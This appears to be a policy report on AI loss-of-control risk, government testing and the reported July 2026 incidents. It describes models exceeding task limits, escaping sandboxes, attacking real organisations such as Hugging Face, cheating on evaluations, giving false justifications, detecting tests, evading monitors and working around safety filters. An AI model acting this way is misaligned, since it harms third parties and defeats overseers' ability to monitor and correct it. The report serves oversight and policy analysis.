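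To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. They let the model attempt it again, studied its written reasoning, and asked it what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies produced similar results.

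So a model can describe a limit correctly and still ignore it. Mythos 5 could have scored well on an evaluation that only tested its knowledge of the rules. The invalid justifications are a separate problem for oversight, because a person or program reading the model's reasoning may accept a false explanation of its actions.

AISI has also studied whether overseers will continue to catch this sort of behaviour. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profit groups. It described how the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention.

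AISI published test results in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Companies now commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and can block an action before it does harm. AISI calls a model "monitorable" to the extent that monitors can catch it when it does something undesirable. In tests before release, AISI found that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. Some were weakening faster than its researchers had expected, according to the accompanying study by Taylor and colleagues.

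### When a model suspects a test

One of the December results casts doubt on behaviour tests in general. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

A propensity evaluation is useful only if a model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Suppose AISI runs a test 100 times and the model mentions in 96 of the runs that it might be under evaluation. Even if it behaves perfectly every time, only the other four runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. A model that misbehaved half the time under those conditions would still have a one-in-16 chance of behaving well in all four runs, and one that misbehaved a tenth of the time would have about a two-in-three chance. Even these four runs are doubtful evidence, because a model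 may detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because of its suspicions. Testers would have to compare its behaviour with and without the clues that give a test away. AISI's sabotage study instead examined how well models can distinguish an evaluation from real use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, puts their accuracy at up to 80% and notes that models adjust their outputs when they detect a test.

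Suspicion can also make a model's behaviour worse. Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and it might have held back if it had treated them as real. A company could dismiss such a result by arguing that the model would never do the same thing outside a test. But the people in the July incident were real, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

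Testers learn rather little when a model that suspects it is being tested behaves well, though bad behaviour is still worrying. As models get better at recognising tests, good results will reassure officials less, unless the tests become much more realistic.

### Loss of control in European and Californian rules

Unlike the British and American governments, the European Union and California have written loss of control into rules for AI companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a "systemic risk". Stix and colleagues explain that companies covered by the code must assess and mitigate that risk. The code also names CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as systemic risks, so a company can't satisfy it with tests for weapons and hacking alone. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

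California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks to include both help with weapons and a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers of the most advanced models must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days.

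Stix and colleagues note that these incidents include loss of control, but under the law it counts only when it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Under the Californian law's strict injury condition, Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code would not have counted as a loss-of-control incident, because it hurt nobody. The European rule requires companies to assess the risk before anything goes wrong. But both rules put the duty on companies, so neither replaces testing by governments.

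### American tests of propensity

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, company scientists and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their list is a useful yardstick because it takes misuse very seriously. It includes harder tests of hacking skill, better measures of how much AI helps would-be makers of biological weapons, and protection against the misuse of models that anyone can download. On loss of control, it prioritizes evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and measurements of models' tendency to undermine human control.

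AISI has published work on both. The US centre keeps most of its testing private. It has published research on cheating in evaluations but hardly any propensity results for named American models.

The companies have done some of this work themselves. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's behaviour in the July incident independently of AISI, and the two published their findings on the same day. Anthropic has an interest in how its model is perceived, so the AISI study makes its account easier to check. No American agency has published anything similar about the incident, even though Anthropic is an American company.

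The missing results matter most to people who rely on American testing. For example, a bank that wants to give an agent access to customers' accounts needs to know how often the agent goes beyond its instructions, and it can't learn much from a classified hacking score.

### Models used only inside companies

AI companies usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them. The testing agreements give governments access before release, but a company may use a model in its own research and infrastructure for months before scheduling a launch, or may never launch it. During that time the model may have access to the company's code and perhaps to the systems that store its weights. A company could therefore lose control of a model that no one outside the company has used.

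AISI has approached the problem through simulation. Its sabotage tests put models in an imitation of an AI company, and its research agenda also includes testing whether a model can insert weaknesses into a developer's code without human monitors noticing, and whether it can break into the developer's infrastructure and steal weights. These tests would show what a model could do inside a company, but finding out what it is actually doing there would require access to the company's own records.

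California has taken a step towards that with Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state gets the company's conclusions but not access to the model or its logs. Participants in the Singapore meeting wanted secure systems that would alert outside authorities when an internal deployment passes a threshold set by regulators, without the company having to reveal trade secrets.

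### AI that does AI research

Some internal models help build their successors. If they make research much faster, a company might develop dangerous systems before its safety staff, or any government, has time to test them. If the internal models also do the safety testing, a fault in one model could hide faults in the next.

Governments have worked on parts of this problem. The joint test of 2024 measured how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet could improve other AI models, and Google DeepMind has agreed to exchange information with AISI on signs of accelerating progress. AISI also studies the use of AI for alignment research. It thinks AI may be able to do some parts of that research but that obstacles may prevent it from doing others, so it wants to identify which parts are suitable.

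Testing what AI systems can do does not show how much of a company's research they do. The Singapore participants concluded that even basic measures still need work. They suggested tracking how research spending and effort are divided between people and machines, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety research is keeping pace with automated progress in capabilities. Companies own most of the necessary data. A government could start by asking each one for the same few figures every quarter, which would be much cheaper than building a new evaluation.

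The participants also pointed out that if AI is used as an overseer, someone has to check the overseer. AISI's research on control protocols and debate is relevant here, but it has not yet produced a method that a regulator could require companies to use.

### A standard for showing control

There is no agreed standard for what evidence a company would need to show that its model is under control, partly because lawmakers and researchers don't agree on what loss of control means. Stix and colleagues quote a US Senate bill, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, that would have the Energy Department evaluate the likelihood of loss of control. The bill's definition of the term includes an AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, this would cover all five models that cheated in AISI's hacking exercises. By contrast, the strictest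 category that Stix and colleagues propose covers only permanent catastrophes such as human extinction.

They sorted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and by how hard each would be to stop. They drew the line between a minor "deviation" and a more serious loss of control at the level of economic damage that American agencies use to identify national-level emergencies. This gives officials something to measure, but economic damage is a crude guide to the severity of an event that people contain in time by luck.

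Stix and colleagues also suggest precautions that don't depend on knowing a model's propensities. A company would first decide whether the setting is high-stakes, such as a power grid or an AI laboratory. It would then remove tools and connections the system doesn't need, and limit what it may do with the rest. An agent that sorts invoices, for example, may need to read a company's accounts but not to move money. Limiting access is good practice whether or not the agent is misaligned, but it gets harder as companies give agents broader jobs.

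A full standard would also have to set a minimum for how well the precautions work. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions still misses one in 20, which might be acceptable for an agent that drafts emails, but not for one that could copy its own weights to an outside server. AISI has sketched "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and has used them to look for gaps in companies' control measures. American agencies have defined what counts as a control incident. These are useful parts of a standard, but none of them sets a minimum level of performance.

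### The power to act on a finding

AISI could not stop a new model's release even if it found that the model regularly sabotaged safety research. It might not even get to run the test, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that by early 2026 Parliament had passed no law making such evaluations compulsory. It argues that compulsory tests would be necessary but not sufficient, because a model that can hide its abilities from testers could still pass.

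The American government showed in June 2026 that it can restrict a model, but the reported reasons concerned misuse and sensitive technology. No published rule provides for the same response to a bad result in a propensity evaluation. Several bills proposed in Congress in late 2026 would let the government block dangerous models, though none has become law.

The EU is better placed on paper, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models under a binding law and the code of practice covers loss of control. But to act on a behaviour test, an official would still have to defend the result against a company arguing that the model behaved that way only because it recognised the test was artificial.

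## What did the escaped AI agents of 2026 show, and how did governments respond?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. Anthropic and AISI soon found that agents had also attacked outsiders during other hacking tests. Over the next four months, American and British leaders talked much more about keeping AI under control, but by early December neither country had passed a national law requiring it.

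### The Hugging Face breach

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to find a hidden flag. OpenAI lowered the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping hackers so that it could measure the most they could do. Each agent worked in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the damage came from a research model that the company never meant to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

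The trouble had started in May and June, while OpenAI was training new research models. Agents that were supposed to be offline and isolated from each other found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages on a shared internal service. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

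Over the next few days the agents broke into Hugging Face, using exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws. They ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind its live service and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Until 19 July they were also breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

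Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour on its premises over six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents used it to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

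The agents were looking for answers. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Most agents soon got the right flags by cheating, but they carried on because they had read in public material about ExploitGym that the grader also checked how a model had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

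### A misuse test without a malicious user

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote mostly about hacking capabilities and defences, though it also mentioned alignment. Five weeks later, it described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It called the breach a "warning shot" and said that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents.

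The breach itself was not loss of control as the second *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because OpenAI could shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing. It was a control incident under the guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA, because neither an operator nor an attacker had told the agents to break in. It was also a cybersecurity incident, because the target was Hugging Face's computers.

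Companies run hacking tests largely to decide which safeguards a model needs before the public can use it. The safeguards that OpenAI lowered were meant to stop users from getting help with cyberattacks. In this case the danger came from agents that went far outside a legitimate assignment from their developer, and no user wanted help with an attack.

The agents' written reasoning shows why a capability test alone would have missed the problem. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, paused, and went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others read the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Most of the attackers were copies of a single model, so a capability score for that model could not have predicted which copies would join in. Only because the capability test went wrong has OpenAI since built a propensity evaluation, which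 measures how likely a model is to compromise infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym.

### Further cases at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All six took place in test environments run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet available.

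The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious code in a public software library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
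- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it concluded that the company was real.

Other companies had similar cases. Irregular also found that OpenAI models had broken into a real website during a test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that by the end of September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case and Meta had disclosed one of its own. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

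AISI's case, in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project, came from one exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. None of the agents broke out of a sandbox, because they already had internet access.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one in five of its runs at AISI, whereas Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. These figures suggest that conditions matter a great deal, although they cover different models and tests and so don't give a general rate of misbehaviour. AISI's agents had internet access, a very hard task and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible to complete within the rules.

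AISI, a government testing body, was testing whether criminals could misuse the models for cyberattacks. It concluded from its own experience that capable agents may also cause harm by going beyond their authorised scope, even when nobody is misusing them. AISI had not designed the test to measure this danger.

### Poor containment or poor alignment?

Many security specialists blamed the test environments. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), experts traced the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to preventable weaknesses that people had built in. Researchers quoted in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) thought companies that remove a model's guardrails could do more to seal the sandbox. Anthropic judged its own three incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures.

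OpenAI's investigation gives this reading some support. The company already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The model was also over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI gave it the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses.

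If containment was the problem, a cyber policy is a reasonable response. Tests of hacking skill can show which models need the strongest sandboxes, and better network defences make break-ins harder.

Others thought better security would not be enough. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expected similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better controls. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that developers have to fix how they train models but do not yet know how. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treated the breach as a textbook case of an AI system trying to succeed at its task in ways nobody intended.

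OpenAI's findings also support this view. During training, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and some were rewarded for answers they got by cheating. The training may therefore have taught the model the habits it later used against Hugging Face. A hard or badly worded task only partly explains what happened at AISI, because in some runs the agent misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

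The two readings explain different parts of what happened. Weak containment explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why they tried. A perfect sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI's model would still have been inclined to break into systems. Anthropic's cases fit the containment reading better than OpenAI's do, because the internet connection was open and the prompt was false. But Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising a real company, and in AISI's later simulations Mythos 5 ignored limits that it could correctly describe.

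The hundredfold improvement is less reassuring when a company runs many tasks. Suppose an agent attacks outside systems in one run out of ten. Cutting that rate by a factor of 100 leaves one run in 1,000, so if the company runs 100,000 tasks, it would still expect about 100 attacks.

OpenAI acted on both readings. It isolated its sandboxes more tightly, extended its monitoring, and began training models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of cheating. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic also temporarily paused some training, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*.

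The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. The timing counts against this in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face reported the attack five days before OpenAI admitted any part in it.

### The August testing framework

The White House finished its framework for testing models' hacking skill at the start of August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Trump had ordered the framework in June, so the breach was not the reason for it. Officials might have added something about runaway agents after the disclosure, but the text is secret.

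The framework would probably have done little to prevent the breach. A company has no obvious reason to volunteer a research model it never plans to release. If OpenAI had submitted the model anyway, a high score for hacking might have led OpenAI to use a stronger sandbox. But the score would not have shown that the model's agents would ignore the limits of their task, as they did during a hacking test of the same kind.

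### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of checks:

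1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team confirms that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are dealt with.

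The accord changed what the administration asked of companies. The June order mentioned agents only as tools of criminals, but the accord also covers models that break into systems when nobody wants them to. It lists alignment alongside the familiar weapons and cyber risks. The checks might also have helped in July, because a team responsible for confirming that the monitors worked could have noticed that OpenAI wasn't running them on its hacking tests.

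But the accord has no enforcement mechanism and creates no legal duties. It leaves checking to companies, their auditors and their boards, not to a government testing body. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, concluded that self-regulation had become Washington's formal response to the safety failures. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president also stressed working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

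New evidence also emerged that self-policing is weak. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Trump still spoke mainly about misuse. He told reporters that if people did not use frontier models for good, "I believe we are going to nab them", and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do it. That is a sensible way to deal with criminals, but no criminal took part in the Hugging Face breach.

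The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much the accord had achieved. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a start, while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

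### State investigations and a lawsuit

State officials acted sooner than Congress. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. These officials were using existing legal powers to investigate what AI agents had done without instructions.

OpenAI also faces a class-action lawsuit in California. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated the state's law against unauthorised computer access, and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. If the court agrees, developers in California could be liable for some of the harm that misaligned agents cause, even without a new AI law.

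### The bills in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how well they would deal with a case like OpenAI's.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on what the regulator chose to test. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This could keep a dangerous model off the market, whether the danger came from misuse or misalignment, but it would not prevent harm the model caused inside the company before then.

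The SAFE AI Act addresses the events of July most directly. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see internal models at work, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as Hugging Face. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. However, it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

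None of the three is law. When Trump signed the accord, he still opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called a consensus in Congress "elusive".

### The British call for human control

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". This would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

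Ministers had usually mentioned weapons and cyberattacks before loss of control, but loss of control was now the prime minister's main subject. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. But a compact would need other countries' agreement, and Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). AISI therefore still relies on voluntary access.

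### Words, money, staff and legal power

| Step | Main risk it targets | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US cyber testing framework, August | Models' hacking skill, mainly as a misuse risk | In place, but voluntary and secret |
| Alabama's subpoena, August | Unauthorised actions by agents | Investigation under existing law |
| White House accord, September | Misuse and misalignment | Signed, with no enforcement |
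| UK security package, October | Mostly cyber and biological threats | £120 million promised to AISI, for any part of its remit |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Dangerous models generally; SAFE AI also covers unintended actions | Not law |
| Burnham's call, November | Loss of control | A new Cabinet committee and a diplomatic aim |

Leaders' statements changed the most. By the end of September, the White House had persuaded six large companies to promise to monitor alignment.

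Funding changed less, and mostly in Britain. The clearest increase after the breach is the £120 million for AISI, which the institute can spend on alignment and control. In the United States, NIST had requested a larger testing centre before the breach.

There is less evidence of a change in staffing. AISI directed attention to the problem by investigating its incident as both a security failure and an alignment failure, and by building monitors that can block an agent during a test. The US centre still had no permanent head and was poorly placed to take on such new work.

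The American government's use of its legal powers hardly changed. In June it restricted access to Anthropic's models over security and misuse concerns, but after the breach it asked for promises from the companies whose agents had attacked outsiders.

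## Did safeguards against misuse come to stand for safety as a whole?

After the break-ins of July 2026, a good result on a misuse test looked less reassuring than before. But the charge that such results had created an illusion of coverage combines three claims:

- The tests cover only some risks.
- Officials, companies or the public take them as evidence of safety in general.
- That mistake led people to do less about the risks the tests leave out.

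Each claim needs its own evidence, because a narrow test doesn't necessarily mislead anyone, and a minister can overstate a result without changing any researcher's plans.

### The tests behind one release

In September 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's checks on both before release. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

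| Risk | Testers named in the card's summary and contents | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic | Could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts |
| Hacking skill | Anthropic | The strongest of any model it had released |
| Attacks on the cyber safeguards | Anthropic and outside testers | No evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1 |
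| Hidden instructions planted in material an agent reads | Anthropic and outside testers | Its most robust model so far on an external benchmark |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic and METR | Low risk, with the model well below the company's own researchers |
| Online influence campaigns | Anthropic | Inconclusive |
| Misaligned behaviour | Anthropic, plus one incident that an outside partner noticed | Slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |
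| Hiding its reasoning or doing covert tasks | Anthropic | Among the most capable models it had tested, so perhaps harder to monitor |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | No section |
| Effects on jobs | None | No section |

The table lists no government. AISI had tested Claude Opus 5's hacking skill, according to Anthropic's July model card, but it did not receive Mythos 5.1. American agencies may have tested Mythos 5.1 without publishing the results, and they would be the natural testers of its nuclear knowledge, since much of that subject is classified.

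The card shows that at least one company, Anthropic, tests for misalignment as well as misuse. It devotes 49 pages to the alignment assessment and 30 to chemical and biological weapons and hacking combined. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cyber tests had made it less certain. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

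The release mostly lacked an outside check on these findings about behaviour. The one outside contribution Anthropic mentions came from a testing partner, who saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but it shows that outsiders can find things worth reporting even when they are not in charge of the alignment assessment.

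A rival model released in the same week had much better coverage from outside evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated two days after Anthropic's, lists alignment evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, and a second AISI evaluation of how easily people can monitor the model. AISI was testing Anthropic's models again by November, when the card for Mythos 5.2 included a section on the institute's tests among its alignment results, as the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show. So at least one government tests how leading models behave, and the gap in Anthropic's September card had more to do with access than with AISI's remit.

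### When a listed test covers less than its name suggests

The tests in a system card's alignment section may not measure a model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look inside a model for signs that it is treating a situation as a test. An automated judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the suspicion was connected to something the model chose to do. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of its transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

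cheema gives Anthropic credit for measuring this at all. The complaint is that the company offers little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results, or which way.

Most tests are also run before release, in artificial settings. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source intelligence and AI safety, and concluded that the main gap in monitoring is between the laboratory and real use. They give the example of a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was assigned to fix a routine bug in December 2025. It selected deleting and rebuilding the live system as the most efficient fix, which caused a 13-hour outage.

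They also found that people tend to check an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful, and gradually let it make decisions they never meant to give up. No test of the model alone could detect this, because the change is in its users. Their study appeared in June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Its proposals for spotting runaway systems from public traces had not been tried on a real case.

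### What public benchmarks cover

Companies also report scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked whether six of these would help a company meet the EU's code of practice. The six contain 194,955 questions in total and include exam questions, common-sense puzzles and a test for social bias.

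There were too many questions to classify by hand, so the researchers used a language model. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tested. The researchers then compared three models' labels with the experts' and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

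They found that 844 of the 194,955 questions, or 0.4%, were relevant to loss of control. Even that overstates the coverage, because 813 of them concern misalignment, and most of these are exam questions about ethical theories. A model could answer those correctly and still ignore its instructions. Excluding all 813 leaves 31 questions, about one in 6,300. No question in the full set tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research.

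But the benchmarks hardly cover misuse either. Prandi and colleagues found 31 questions on hacking and 17 on CBRN weapons. If official attention to misuse had shaped these benchmarks, they should have contained far more such questions. Most of the questions test general knowledge, reliability or bias, and five of the six benchmarks are general-purpose tools that companies were already using to advertise their models.

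Some of the study's contrasts are weaker than they look. Its figure for coverage of harmful manipulation reaches 88% only because the researchers counted questions about bias and "hallucination" (a model making things up) as relevant to manipulation. They treated most ordinary exam questions as tests of hallucination, since a model can get them wrong. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, even though they had found that OpenAI and Anthropic use them, so the figure of 17 understates how much companies test for weapons knowledge.

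The study therefore shows that a high score on popular benchmarks provides almost no information about loss of control. It doesn't show what governments test, because AISI and the US centre rely largely on their own evaluations. There is strong evidence that tests leave out important risks, but only weak evidence that they cover nothing except misuse.

### Statements that treat misuse tests as clearance

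The clearest statement linking a release to misuse safeguards comes from a company, Anthropic. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards against misuse, "which allows us to make it available to all users". Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so both would share any tendency to deceive or to exceed instructions.

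The sentence explains why one version is open to everyone and the other is not, though out of context it sounds as if protection against misuse were enough for a public release. The same announcement also has a section on safety and alignment. The sentence is evidence that Anthropic decides how widely to share a model based on the risk of misuse, but it doesn't show that Anthropic considers a model safe once it resists misuse.

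Other companies have released models on similar grounds. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The reasoning is that even if a model has a dangerous skill, the company can release it because the safeguards stop users from getting at that skill.

OpenAI's formal ratings follow the same pattern. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has three "tracked categories", all of them capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. These ratings cover how dangerous the model's skills might be but not its honesty, although the card also includes a section on deception.

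Anthropic has tried to build a comparable argument for misalignment. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misaligned models before weapons. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that unknown, severe misalignment present in all situations is very unlikely. Anthropic relies on monitoring and other barriers for the remaining risk. The report also lists the argument's weak points, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. At least one leading company has therefore assessed misalignment separately, with its own evidence, instead of relying on misuse results.

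In Britain, the most misleading official statement is still the December 2025 press release that described safeguards as making AI behave as intended. The American testing framework is harder to judge because its rules are secret. If an agency approved of a model after a hacking test, outsiders could not tell whether officials meant "this model is not a serious hacking risk" or "this model is safe".

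### Statements that refuse that reading

At the Labour Party's conference in September 2026, Fortune magazine asked Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, about a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could cause human extinction. He replied that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" and named three concerns: cyberattacks, AI tools that raise biochemical risks, and models that go beyond what people asked of them. The third is a form of misalignment, though he listed it after the two misuse risks.

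Narayan argued that countries need stronger defences, but he did not call for a wider range of tests. Stan (2026) reports in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* that he also thought it took severe "logical loops" to turn the third concern into a threat to human existence. So he rejected the idea that testing makes a country safe, but not because he thought the tests covered the wrong things.

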